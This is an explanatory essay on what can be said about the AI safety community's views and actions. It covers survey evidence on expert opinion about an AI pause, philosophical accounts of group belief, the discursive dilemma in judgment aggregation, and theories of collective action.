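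Undecided people complicate this further. In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, a 2025 survey of 1,509 American adults, 67% favoured pausing the development of AI that can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations were in place. Another 16% opposed this and 17% were unsure. It is fair to say that most Americans surveyed favoured such a pause, but not that most strongly favoured it, since only 36% did. If 45% had been in favour, 20% opposed and 35% unsure, supporters would have outnumbered opponents by more than two to one without being a majority.

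No threshold suits every purpose, and writers have little need for one. They can write "52% of voters", "about two-thirds" or "nearly everyone" as easily as "the community", and readers can then judge whether the share is large enough.

### Severin Field's survey

A writer can say "about two-thirds of AI safety researchers" only if somebody has counted. Few surveys have separated the answers of safety researchers from those of other AI experts. One that did is *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), for which Severin Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses. Most of those he approached had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He also wrote to about a hundred doctoral students, some twenty LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, where he was a fellow. Respondents rated their agreement with nine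 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some statements concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. The table gives the average ratings for five of the nine statements.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
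| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The groups differed widely on the first statement. On average, safety researchers disagreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, while academics and people in industry leaned slightly towards agreeing. The groups hardly differed on whether safety work wastes time, and industry respondents disagreed most firmly that it does.

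But very few safety researchers took part. Field puts them at 9.3% of respondents, which would be about ten people out of 111. But this percentage and two of the other three he gives for occupational groups don't match any whole number of people out of 111. All four match if only 86 people stated their occupation, eight of them safety researchers. Probably only seven safety researchers gave ratings, since all nine of their average ratings match a whole number divided by seven.

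Seven ratings average 1.57 if they add up to 11, which can happen in several ways. Three people may have answered 1 and four answered 2, in which case they all rejected the claim that the risks are overstated. Or six may have answered 1 and one answered 5, in which case one safety researcher in the sample strongly agreed with it.

The seven safety researchers were also not randomly selected. Most came from the ERA fellowship, and people who think the dangers of AI are exaggerated don't usually apply for a fellowship in AI safety. Field acknowledges that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond, and he hoped to reduce the problem by reporting the three groups separately. Doing so stops the safety researchers from distorting the overall result, but it doesn't make seven people, mostly from one programme, representative of their field.

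The answers from the whole sample show how much the result depends on the question's wording. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since a person can think a danger is exaggerated and still want engineers to take it seriously. But a journalist could use this one survey to report either that AI experts are worried about catastrophe or that a large share of them think the worry is overblown.

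The closest Field's questionnaire came to the subject of a pause was a question about when humanity should build AGI. The safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon". This is some evidence that the ones he reached wanted to go slowly, but not that they would support a law or a treaty to enforce delay, which he didn't ask about.

### Interviews and audiences

The 17 interviews in *Big Picture AI Safety* went into more depth, but they are now dated. Euan McLean conducted them between March 2023 and February 2024. Five of the experts thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind existed, and three complained that the AI safety community was too cosy with these companies. Three opposed campaigning for a pause and one supported it.

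Three interviewees opposing a pause and one supporting it doesn't show that the field opposed a pause by three to one. McLean warned against this sort of inference. He didn't raise every topic in every interview, so when he writes that three people held a view, the other fourteen may have agreed, disagreed or never discussed it. Thirteen interviewees' opinions on a pause are unknown, so the number in favour could have been anything from one to fourteen of the seventeen, or 6% to 82%.

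Some readers objected that the people he had chosen did not represent the field, and leaned too much towards AI companies and the circle around their largest philanthropic funder. McLean had already said that his sample was not representative. He looked for people with varied opinions and backgrounds, for seniority, and for those he could easily reach. Nobody from MIRI was available, although several interviewees criticised it. Choosing people for variety is a sensible way to discover which views exist in a field, but a bad way to learn how common they are, because it over-represents rare opinions. The interviews are good evidence that senior people in AI safety disagreed about pausing and about the companies, but not of which side was larger.

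A survey at Harvard in March 2026 shows how self-selection can affect results. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, questioned the audience at an event where Soares spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the questions both before and after. Asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, the median respondent chose the range around 50% beforehand and the range around 70% afterwards. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5%, among 1,321 respondents.

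Kestin and Soares give several reasons for the gap, including the years between the surveys and an added instruction to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. They also acknowledge that people who attend a talk with such a title are unlikely to be typical. Responses to another question give a clearer idea of how large this effect probably is. Before the talk began, 93% of attendees agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey.

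These were members of the public, and only ten described their prior knowledge of the subject as expert. None of the ten raised their estimate after the talk, and two lowered it. A careless writer could still report the 70% as what "people who follow AI risk" believe. A survey at any gathering of the AI safety community carries a similar risk, because organisers choose whom to invite and people choose whether to come. If the organisers also recommend essays to read beforehand, they may have caused some of the agreement they measure.

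### Which statements the evidence supports

Larger surveys exist, but they mostly cover people outside the AI safety field. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,007 American voters in June 2026. The majority in its title refers to voters who preferred required safeguards both to no regulation and to a ban. Tech Brew (2025) reported on a survey of AI researchers in general. The survey's authors complained that "the loud voices of a few powerful people" were drowning out a wide range of views, which is a good reason to ask more people, but their respondents were not a sample of the AI safety field either.

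The existing evidence supports some modest statements. It is safe to say that some AI safety experts opposed campaigning for a pause in 2023 and early 2024, since "some" requires only a few people and McLean found three. It is also reasonable to say that AI safety researchers are less inclined than other AI experts to dismiss catastrophic risk. Field's seven respondents are weak evidence for this, but we would expect people who chose this work to take the danger more seriously than people who didn't.

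No representative sample of AI safety researchers was asked in these surveys whether they want a pause, support a particular form of regulation, or approve of working for AI companies. Anyone who says that most of the field wants a pause, or that most of it rejects one, is therefore guessing, and the same is true of claims about the other two questions.

Evidence that a group's members are concerned doesn't show what they would do about it. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a forum post, proposes that researchers at the leading companies pledge to walk out together under agreed conditions, and its plan includes a survey. The post notes that earlier surveys have shown that researchers have safety concerns. To find out how many would stop work because of those concerns, someone has to ask them.

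A better survey could be fairly small. If the field has 1,000 members and a list of them exists, about 280 answers from a random sample would give percentages accurate to within roughly five points, 95 times out of 100. Getting those particular people to answer is harder. When only a tenth of them reply, as in Field's survey, the margin of error doesn't account for the possibility that the other nine-tenths think differently, and emailing more people doesn't fix that. Researchers would have to follow up with people who ignored the first message and guarantee anonymity to employees who fear for their jobs. They should also ask who would have to pause and on what conditions, because a person may favour an international agreement and oppose a halt by one company. It would also be worth asking all respondents what they think their colleagues would say, in case the field resembles the board with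 the obnoxious chief executive.

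## A group's position as a commitment or a decision

Even a perfect survey can miss a group's position. Suppose ten friends are deciding where to camp. Each friend's favourite place is unacceptable to someone else, so after a long discussion they settle on Banff, which none of them thinks is best. When asked why they are going there, they say they believe it is the best option. A survey of the ten would find no support for that statement. The philosopher Mohammad Shokri uses this example in *Group Belief* to explain Margaret Gilbert's objection to counting opinions. On her view, the friends' position is a commitment they have made to each other.

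### Joint commitment

Gilbert (1987), in *Modelling collective belief*, proposed that a group believes something when its members jointly accept it. She argued that this is closer than a count of opinions to what people ordinarily mean by a group's belief. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of her later work, members form a joint commitment by each openly showing that they are ready to uphold a view with the others "as a body", which means acting together as one person who held that view would. They can show this at different times and without words, and silence can be enough. Each understands that nobody is committed until all have shown that they are ready. Once all have done so, and all know it, each member owes it to the others to do their part, and the others are entitled to rebuke anyone who doesn't.

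Suppose five researchers at a small institute have to answer a government consultation on AI. Two want a ban on larger models, two want voluntary standards and one wants the government to wait. They settle on licensing, which none of them would have chosen, and all five nod when the draft is read out. If one of them then tells a newspaper that licensing is a mistake, his colleagues can complain that he has gone back on what they agreed. He could have avoided the complaint by saying that this was his personal opinion. On Gilbert's account, members need only run their joint work on the assumption that the group's view is true, and avoid flatly contradicting it when they speak as members. They don't have to believe it, or behave in private as if they did.

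The researcher can't cancel the commitment by changing his mind. He can break it, perhaps for a good reason, but it lasts until all five agree to drop it. Gilbert thinks it binds him even if the others pressured him into it.

Her account also explains how two committees with the same members can differ over spandex. The members committed themselves to a view on it when acting as the Dress Code committee, but not when acting as the Phone committee.

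Whether members have the right to rebuke a dissenter is a useful test of whether the AI safety community has committed itself to a position. If a researcher says at a conference that a pause would be a mistake, her colleagues may call her wrong, or even reckless. But they can't complain that she has broken an agreement, unless she belongs to an organisation or a campaign that has backed a pause. Working in the field for years without objecting doesn't count as silent agreement either. Silence can signal agreement in a meeting, because everyone there knows what the proposal is and when to object to it, but the AI safety community as a whole holds no such meetings.

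Raimo Tuomela, another philosopher of groups, objected that Gilbert's account suits reading clubs and small committees better than large organisations. A worker on an IBM assembly line has never expressed readiness to uphold a view about the company's profits, yet IBM can have one. Gilbert answers that the directors can be jointly committed to a view, which by convention counts as the company's. Tuomela reaches a similar result more directly by saying that the operative members jointly accept a view as the group's in the course of their duties, and that the other members ought to go along with it. Both accounts work for a company, but they don't help with the AI safety community, which has no board and no convention that would make a board's view its own.

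Deborah Tollefsen has raised a more basic objection, that the account is circular. It explains a group's belief as a commitment by its members to believe something as a body, which seems to presuppose the idea being explained. Gilbert replied that "plural subject", her term for people committed in this way, is a technical term that doesn't appear in the definition of the commitment. Tollefsen doubts that ordinary people have such technical concepts in mind when they agree on something. Still, the five researchers seem to know well enough what they agreed to, whether or not the definition is circular.

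### Belief or acceptance

Some philosophers say that the campers and the researchers have accepted something without believing it. To accept a claim is to go along with it for some purpose, even if you think it is false. Shokri imagines a game of chess in which his friend's pawn reaches the far side of the board, and they agree to use his captured black queen as her second white queen. Both commit to treating the piece as white for the rest of the game, though neither believes that it is.

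K. Brad Wray lists four differences between belief and acceptance. People can accept something without believing it, but not the reverse. They often accept things because of their goals. Believing something involves a tendency to feel that it is true. Acceptance, unlike belief, is voluntary. Wray concludes that Gilbert's examples of group belief are really cases of acceptance, since groups adopt their views voluntarily, with goals in mind, and without the members having to believe them. Tollefsen answers that the inability to believe at will may be a limitation of human minds that groups don't share. Gilbert replies that Wray and his allies simply assume that group belief must have every feature of individual belief.

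Jennifer Lackey's criticism, as Shokri reports it, is harder to answer. Suppose the directors of an AI company all think its new model is dangerous but agree that the company will maintain that it is safe. If their agreement is a joint commitment in Gilbert's sense, the company believes the model is safe, so it isn't lying when it tells its customers that. But it obviously is lying. Lackey points out that lies and bullshit both involve the absence of belief, so an account that implies a group believes its own lies and bullshit must be wrong.

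Gilbert's defenders could reply that the directors have only agreed to say that the model is safe. If they believed it as a body, they would also run the company on that assumption instead of quietly buying insurance against accidents. This reply works if the directors say one thing in public and act on another in private, but not if they run the whole company on the false assumption because admitting the truth would be too damaging.

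Lackey holds that a group believes a claim only if enough of its operative members believe it, and calls a compromise like the one over Banff the group's "official position". Lackey also describes a group that considers the same evidence twice and changes its verdict on the second occasion only to save time, although no member believes the new verdict. Lackey thinks beliefs are more stable than that. Shokri replies that a shortage of time can be a good reason too, and that group beliefs would be very rare if every compromise were only an official position.

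Shokri's alternative still requires members to believe something, but changes what they have to believe. A group believes a claim if and only if a sufficient majority of its members believe it "given group-based considerations" and are mutually aware that they do. He compares this to someone who thinks a new Honda CR-V is the best car to buy but can't afford one, and so also thinks an old Civic is the best choice in his circumstances. Each camper similarly believes, without contradiction, that Banff isn't the best place as far as he is concerned, but that it is the best place given what the ten of them can agree on.

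His account also covers groups that never agreed to anything. In another of his examples, the same friends used to wear dresses, but after they started spending time together they came to believe that jeans are cooler. Nobody proposed this, and a friend who wears a dress tomorrow breaks no commitment. It still seems natural to say that the group thinks jeans are cool, and Gilbert's account doesn't easily explain why.

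Shokri's proposal is weak on matters of fact. A camper can sincerely think that Banff is best given what his friends want, but it is unclear what a director would be thinking if he considered a model dangerous and also "safe, given the company's considerations". Shokri would call this pretence, since he says that membership must give people good reasons to take the claim as true. But his group-based considerations include power relations and mutual expectations, and he counts a shortage of time as a reason, though none of these is evidence that a model is safe.

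Reporters usually don't need to settle who is right. A reporter writing about the institute's position on licensing only needs to know what the institute adopted. But someone who accuses a group of lying also has to show that the people responsible didn't believe what they had agreed to say.

### Three camps and a pause

The five researchers reached a compromise, but a group may prefer to vote. Suppose the AI safety community consists of three camps of equal size, A, B and C (unrelated to Tegmark's Camps A and B). They all agree that a pause deserves support only if it would reduce risk and governments could enforce it. A thinks both conditions hold. B thinks a pause would reduce risk but couldn't be enforced, and C thinks it could be enforced but wouldn't reduce risk.

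| | Would a pause reduce risk? | Is it enforceable? | Should we support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each camp's answers are consistent, but the majority answers to the three questions are not. Two-thirds of the community think a pause would reduce risk, two-thirds think it is enforceable, and two-thirds oppose it. Even if both counted correctly, a pollster who asked only the first two questions would give readers the impression that the community wants a pause, while one who asked only the third would report that it doesn't.

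Legal scholars first noticed the problem in courts with several judges. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) give the example of three judges who must find a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it. One judge accepts both points, another accepts only that there was a contract, and the third accepts only that he broke it. Most of the judges then think there was a contract and most think he broke it, but most also think he isn't liable. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma, because it can arise wherever people discuss logically connected questions.

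The conflict is even sharper in another of their examples, in which three of a company's worker-owners consider giving up a pay rise to buy protection against electric shocks. Each will agree only if the danger is serious, the protection is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these premises, so every premise has the support of two workers, but all three oppose the sacrifice.

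Even when a large majority of a group accepts each premise, most members may reject at least one. If each of *n* premises has the support of a share *s* of the group, the share that accepts all of them can be as low as 1 − *n*(1 − *s*), or zero if that number is negative. With two premises at 80% support each, at least 60% of the group must accept both. With three, the minimum falls to 40%, and with five it is zero. An opinion about a pause may well rest on five premises, including what China would do and whether researchers would make good use of the time.

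### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit proved that no rule for combining people's judgments, whether majority voting or another, can meet a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. The first, universal domain, requires the rule to work whatever the members think, provided each member's own judgments are rational. The second, anonymity, requires that it make no difference who holds which opinion. The third, systematicity, requires the rule to treat all propositions alike, so that if the same people accept two propositions, the group accepts both or neither.

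The group's judgments must also be rational in the same sense as each member's. They must be complete (the group accepts either each proposition on the agenda or its negation), consistent (it never accepts both), and deductively closed (it accepts any proposition on the agenda that follows from others it accepts). The theorem applies to any group of two or more people who judge at least two separate propositions, along with the claim that both are true and the denial of that claim.

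The three camps show why no rule succeeds. Suppose each camp is one person. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that whether the group accepts a proposition depends only on how many people accept it. Three propositions have exactly two supporters each: that a pause would reduce risk, that it is enforceable, and that these two claims are not both true. The group must therefore accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, it has not accepted that the two claims are not both true, so completeness requires it to accept that they are both true. It follows that a pause would reduce risk, which the group did not accept.

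The proof extends to larger groups with an odd number of members by adding people in pairs, where one person accepts both claims and the other rejects both. A group with an even number of members can split equally over whether both claims are true. A rule that treats equal numbers equally must then accept both the proposition that both are true and its negation, or accept neither.

Groups can still reach rational positions, but only by giving up one of the conditions. They might drop completeness and demand a larger majority. List and Pettit report that for three questions like these, requiring more than two-thirds support prevents contradictions. The three camps would then have no position on any of the questions, since each majority is exactly two-thirds. A group could also drop anonymity and let its chair settle conflicts.

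The third way out is for members to disagree in a more orderly way, which limits the combinations of opinions the rule has to handle. If a camp that accepts neither claim replaces C, the camps can be lined up with B between A and the new camp, so that on each question everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. Majority voting then gives B's opinions, which are consistent, that a pause would reduce risk but is unenforceable and therefore doesn't deserve support. Discussion might lead members to disagree in this orderly way, but it isn't guaranteed to.

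List and Pettit also consider letting the group contradict itself or ignore what follows from its own judgments. They reject both options because the resulting judgments could hardly guide action.

### Voting on premises or on the conclusion

The remaining option is to give up systematicity and treat some questions as more basic than others. If an institute divided like the three camps votes on the premises and lets the conclusion follow, it will support a pause that two-thirds of its staff oppose. If it votes only on the conclusion, it will oppose the pause but have trouble explaining why. It can't say that a pause is useless or that it is unenforceable, because most of its staff disagree with each claim.

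A premise-based procedure therefore suits a court or a regulator, which has to give reasons and apply them in later cases. A conclusion-based procedure seems better when the members themselves bear the burden of the decision. The three workers would be right to feel cheated if a vote on the premises took away a pay rise they all wanted to keep.

Members can also disagree about which questions are the premises. One member might start from the two claims about risk and enforcement and use them to decide whether to support a pause. Another might be more confident that supporting a pause would be a mistake, and infer that one of the claims must be false. List and Pettit see no independent feature that distinguishes premises from conclusions.

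Voting on premises also gives people a reason to lie. If the members of B see that a vote on the premises will commit the institute to a pause, they can vote against the claim that a pause would reduce risk, even though they believe it. The claim then loses two to one, and the pause fails. The institute is then on record as considering a pause useless, though only C thinks so. In a direct vote on the pause, B could have got the same result honestly.

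### What a group agent needs

Groups that decide issues one at a time can run into the dilemma without noticing. In another of List and Pettit's examples, a political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it must decide whether to cut other spending. A different majority may prevail each time, and unless the party checks each vote against the earlier ones, it can end up with a programme that no government could carry out.

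In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit asked what makes a group an agent in its own right. According to List's summary of their answer in *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, an agent has beliefs about its surroundings, goals, and the capacity to pursue those goals in line with its beliefs. Humans and cats fit this definition, and in principle robots can too. A group fits it if its members are organised so that some states of the organisation play the role that beliefs and goals play in a person.

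The discursive dilemma shows that, to commit to a position, a group needs a procedure for forming views, a way to notice and repair conflicts between them, and members who will act on the result even when they voted against it. Repairing a conflict sometimes means overruling the majority on a particular question, so the group's view on a question can't always be determined by what its members think about that question alone. It still depends on their opinions and contributions taken together.

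A group doesn't have to be perfectly rational to be an agent, since people often contradict themselves and are still agents. But we have no reason to assume that every group is an agent, as we do with human beings, so List puts the burden of proof on whoever says that a group is one. For example, a crowd in a stampede moves in one direction, but the best explanation is that each person is reacting to the people nearby.

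### Aggregate, common and corporate attitudes

List uses this idea to separate three kinds of attitude that people often confuse when they talk about groups.

| Kind | What it consists in | Does it need a group agent? | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate | A summary of members' attitudes | No | 60% of a sample of researchers favour a treaty |
| Common | Every member holds it, believes that the others do, and so on | No | A safety team all want more testing, and know it |
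| Corporate | The group holds it as an agent | Yes | An institute's board adopts a policy on licensing |

Aggregate attitudes, the kind the summative account describes, need no contact between members. List's examples include climate scientists' belief in human-caused climate change and teenagers' liking for Facebook. Betting market prices are also a summary of this kind, because they reflect how likely traders think an event is.

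Common attitudes help people act when nobody wants to go first. List cites the political scientist Gerry Mackie's study of how foot-binding ended in China. Parents formed associations and publicly pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. Each family could then give up the custom without fearing that its daughters would be unable to marry.

People can also be wrong about what they have in common. List mentions a survey suggesting that in 1968 most white American adults greatly overestimated other whites' support for racial segregation. Such a mistake can keep a practice going just as a real common attitude can. Researchers at an AI company who privately wanted to slow down might keep working at full speed because each assumed the others disagreed. But a real common attitude has to be unanimous, so a community divided over a pause can't have one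 in favour of it.

A corporate attitude can exist without the other two. List notes that a state may act on beliefs formed by its intelligence services about matters most citizens have never considered. Similarly, an AI company might have a policy on a biological risk that most of its employees have never heard of.

### Does the AI safety community hold any position?

These ideas suggest an argument against most statements about what the community thinks. Only group agents hold positions, and the AI safety community isn't a group agent, so it holds no positions. The conclusion follows, but both premises are open to challenge.

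People often attribute views to groups that are not agents, which counts against the first premise. Broncano-Berrocal's examples include Catholics, the market and a mob. Similarly, a newspaper can report what climate scientists think about climate change, even though they have no committee to adopt a view. In Shokri's example, a group of friends thinks jeans are cool without having decided anything. Even List, who reserves corporate attitudes for group agents, allows other groups to have aggregate and common attitudes.

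The premise is true only if "position" means a corporate attitude, which a group adopts and can be expected to act on. Climate scientists have no position as a community in that sense, though nearly all of them may share an opinion. So the argument shows at most that the AI safety community has no position of this kind. A writer could still report what share of its members favour a treaty.

The second premise is open to doubt, though it looks safer because the community has no vote or membership roll. List defines an agent by how it functions, so a group might count as one without a written constitution. When a new danger emerges, people discuss it on the community's forums, and researchers and funders turn to it. An observer who knew nothing about the people involved might well conclude that a single agent was pursuing a goal.

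Markets also move people and money towards new opportunities without anyone deciding it, so this behaviour is weak evidence of agency. The community's members also work against each other. Some build powerful models at Anthropic, while others protest outside its office. A single agent could also support opposing sides to reduce its risk, as an investor does by buying shares in two rival firms. But the investor chose both and can sell either, whereas no one chose the community's mix of company researchers and protesters, and no one can change it for everyone. The main funder can revise its own grants, which is a reason to treat the funder, but not the whole field, as an agent.

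The second premise still holds under List's burden of proof. It could become false if the community set up an assembly with the authority to decide for its members and enough of them acted on its decisions.

Institutes and companies inside the community are in a different situation. A group can act without its members being unanimous. Flanagan (2018) points out that people also attribute actions to boards, legislatures and courts whose members disagree and settle the matter by a vote. As with the kennel club and the leash law, the position is the group's if the people with authority to decide adopted it, so an AI company can oppose a bill that many of its safety researchers would welcome.

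Such organisations are also accountable for what follows from their positions. If an institute says in January that a pause would reduce risk, in June that governments could enforce one, and in September that it opposes a pause, a critic can ask it to withdraw one of these statements or give a further reason for its opposition. The same three answers from surveys of the AI safety community would not show that anyone was inconsistent, because A, B and C could have produced them without any of them changing their mind.

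## When separate acts make one collective action

A community that cannot adopt a position might still act, since people often act together without a board or a vote. It isn't always obvious from outside whether they have. In his 1990 essay *Collective Intentions and Actions*, John Searle imagined people sitting around a park who run to a shelter in the middle when it starts to rain. Each wants to stay dry and would run whatever the others did. He then imagined dancers in an outdoor ballet whose choreography has them converge on that spot. They make exactly the same movements as the people caught in the rain, but only the dancers are doing something together.

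Since the movements are identical, Searle concluded that the two groups differ in what they intend. Everyone in the rain has the intention "I am running to the shelter". Each dancer also intends to run, but as part of something "we" are doing.

People can have the same goal, and know that they do, without acting together. Searle's example, which Kirk Ludwig (2007) recounts in *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior*, is a group of business school graduates who have all learned Adam Smith's theory that people benefit humanity by pursuing their own interests. Each sets out to help humanity by getting rich and knows that the others are doing the same, but each pursues this goal alone.

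People in AI safety can be in the same position as the graduates. One studies deception in AI models, another lobbies for a law, and a third earns a high salary and gives most of it away. All three want to prevent a catastrophe, and each knows that the others do, but it doesn't follow that the lobbying is an action of all three together.

Searle thought that "we" intentions can't be built out of individual intentions. He also thought that they exist entirely in individual minds, so a person could have one while hallucinating his partners. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if none of the performers knew of the others' intentions, it would be a complete accident that they acted together.

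Ludwig makes a similar point with an example in which three inmates of separate institutions each dream that an angel has ordered them to blow up the Golden Gate Bridge with partners they will never meet. By coincidence, they all escape, plant explosives at three different points and set them off on the same afternoon. They destroy the bridge, but they don't intentionally do it together. If a real organiser had approached each of them and assigned the three jobs, they would have intentionally destroyed it together, even without learning each other's names. People who have never met can therefore act together, as long as something other than luck connects their intentions.

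### Bratman's conditions

Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, tries to describe this connection using only the ordinary intentions of individuals. Suppose that two people share an intention to travel to Boston together. In Bratman's model, five things are true of them:

1. Each intends that they travel to Boston together.
2. Each intends that they do so partly because the other intends it too, which rules out throwing the other into the trunk of a car.
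3. Each intends that their more detailed plans fit together, and that they respond to each other along the way.
4. Each will keep the intention, other things being equal, if and only if the other does.
5. Each is in a position to know most of this about the other.

Disagreements are most likely to break the third condition. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, two people intend to paint a house together, but one plans to paint it all green and the other all purple. Their plans don't mesh, so they don't yet share an intention to paint the house. But plans can mesh without being the same. If one painter cares only about the colour and the other only about finishing by Sunday, both can get what they want.

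People can also share an intention without settling everything in advance. Bratman stresses that human plans are usually partial, and that a shared intention gives people a framework for bargaining over the rest. Two institutes could share an intention to campaign for a law on testing AI models before they agree on who should run the tests. But each must intend that their plans will end up compatible. If one would rather lose the law than let companies test their own models, and the other would rather lose it than involve a government agency, they don't actually share the intention.

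Margaret Gilbert thinks that people who act together always have a joint commitment, which obliges each of them to continue and gives the others a right to rebuke anyone who doesn't. Bratman disagrees. He imagines musicians who have read Ayn Rand's defenses of self-interest and insist that they have no obligations to each other. They can still play a string quartet together, because each intends that they play it and adjusts to the others. If he is right, the lack of a right to rebuke is evidence that people have not committed themselves to a position, but it doesn't show that they never acted together.

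Bratman sets aside the complications of larger groups, and he offers his conditions as sufficient for acting together, not as necessary. An act can therefore fail some of these conditions and still be collective. In one of Ludwig's examples, two criminals agree to stick to a cover story if the police catch them. Under interrogation, each comes to expect that the other will confess but keeps to the story anyway. Ludwig thinks they have frustrated the police together, even though neither believed the other was doing his part.

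### Taking part without sharing the goal

Many people who take part in a large undertaking don't care whether it succeeds. Christopher Kutz proposed a weaker condition that covers them. Each person only has to intend to contribute to what the group does, by helping to bring it about, forming part of it or expressing it. Kutz called this a "participatory intention", a term he coined in 2000 according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Shared Agency*. He doesn't require people to intend the result, as Salomone-Sehr explains in *How to be minimalist about shared agency* (2023). A bored press officer who writes announcements for a campaign she expects to fail has a participatory intention, and so takes part in the campaign.

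Salomone-Sehr thinks even this is too demanding. He describes a ballet company of narcissists under an authoritarian choreographer. Each dancer intends only to stick to his own steps, and would happily dance alone if the others didn't appear, since he would have the audience to himself. None of them intends to contribute to a group performance, but they plainly give one. A defender of Kutz could answer that a dancer who accepts a part from the company's choreographer already intends to do his part in the company's dance, however he feels about his colleagues. Salomone-Sehr replies that if the choreographer turned the piece into a solo, the dancer would carry on without changing anything.

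His own proposal drops shared intentions. People act together if and only if their activities conform to a common plan and the plan helps explain why they all conform to it. The second condition excludes coincidences, such as two strangers who happen to pick up plastic bottles on the same beach on the same day. Both act as a clean-up plan would require, but no plan explains why they are both there.

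On this last account, people can act together without knowing it. That makes the account easy to abuse, because someone who dislikes a movement can always imagine a plan that its members' actions would fit. But an accuser who relies on Salomone-Sehr's definition needs evidence that a plan existed and that it led these people to act as they did. Minutes of a meeting or a list of tasks would be good evidence, but the mere fact that their actions served the same end would not.

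### One event with several agents

Part of the confusion over collective action comes from grammar. "We sang the national anthem" can mean that each of us sang it, perhaps in different years and countries, or that we sang it together. Ludwig calls the first the distributive reading and the second the collective reading. He explains them by treating a sentence about an action as a statement that an event occurred and that someone was its agent:

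- **Distributive:** for every member of the group there is an event of singing the anthem of which that member is the only agent.
- **Collective:** there is an event of singing the anthem of which every member of the group, and nobody else, is an agent.

The two differ mainly in the order of "every member" and "there is an event". If G is the group, the first has the form ∀x∈G ∃e and the second ∃e ∀x∈G.

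Ludwig (2017), in *Actions and Events in Plural Discourse*, illustrates the collective reading with a boat. If Brutus builds the first half and Cassius the second, they can say that they built a boat, though neither can say that he did. On Ludwig's analysis, this takes two agents and one boat-building, with no third agent called "Brutus and Cassius". Two people can even block a doorway together by accident, and it would be odd to think that this created a new agent. So a group can do something without being a group agent, the kind of organised body that List and Pettit describe. In his review of Ludwig's book *From Individual to Plural Agency*, Raimo Tuomela accepts that groups are not agents in the strict sense but argues that they can be agents in a looser sense, through what their members do, which leaves open the question of which members acted.

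Some cases fall between joint and individual action. "Rodgers, Hart and Hammerstein wrote musicals" seems true, although the three never wrote one together and none of them wrote one alone. Rodgers wrote some with Hart and others with Hammerstein. "AI safety researchers founded a dozen institutes" is probably similar, with different groups founding different institutes, rather than one large committee founding them all or one person founding each.

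Taken strictly, the collective reading requires every member of the group to be an agent of the action, which is very demanding for a large group. If the AI safety community has 1,000 members and 999 of them build something, the sentence "the members of the community built it" is false on Ludwig's analysis. In ordinary speech, people say that the villagers built a school even if a few of them didn't help. This exaggeration is harmless when almost everyone helped, but not when twelve people built the school and the other villagers didn't know about it until it opened.

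### How much disagreement a joint act allows

Suppose ten people in a reading group on AI policy are considering holding a public conference. Ana hopes it will lead to a pause in AI development. Ben hopes it will expose the weaknesses in the case for a pause. Carla thinks it is a waste of money and says so, but she books the hall when the others go ahead. Dev thinks it will do harm, refuses to help, and writes to the speakers asking them to stay away. Ellen is abroad and hasn't heard about it. The other five help willingly.

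Ana and Ben can hold the conference together even though neither wants the other's hopes to come true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the similar example of representatives from rival parties who pass a law together, each for reasons that the other finds unacceptable. Bratman's conditions allow this because they concern people's plans, not their reasons for them. Ana and Ben would no longer meet those conditions if Ana insisted on closing the conference with a call for a pause and Ben insisted that there be no such call. The encyclopedia adds that some motives, such as wanting to control one's partner, may spoil a shared activity even if the plans mesh.

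Carla is one of the people who held the conference. She intended to do her part and did it, which is enough to make her a participant on Kutz's account. But it would be wrong to say that she endorsed the conference. In an extreme example that Salomone-Sehr borrows from Bratman, British prisoners of war worked under threat with Japanese troops to build the bridge over the River Kwai. Taking part in a collective action is therefore weak evidence of approving of it, unless the participants were free to refuse and had little to lose by refusing.

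Dev did not hold the conference, and it would be unfair to say he did just because he belongs to the reading group. If the group's rules let a majority decide, "the reading group held a conference" may still be true, and Dev then belongs to a group that did something he opposed. If it has no such rules, the accurate statement is that eight of its ten members held a conference.

Ellen's case depends on why she wrote the reading list. Suppose she wrote it two years ago for her students, and the organisers now hand it out. She has contributed to the conference, but she didn't help to hold it, and no plan for a conference explains why she wrote the list. If Ana had instead asked her for a new list without saying what it was for, Salomone-Sehr's account would count her as an unknowing participant. Kutz's account would not, because it requires a participatory intention, and she could not intend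 to contribute to something she had never heard of. Most people would probably hesitate to say that she held a conference, though they might say that Ana used her to hold one.

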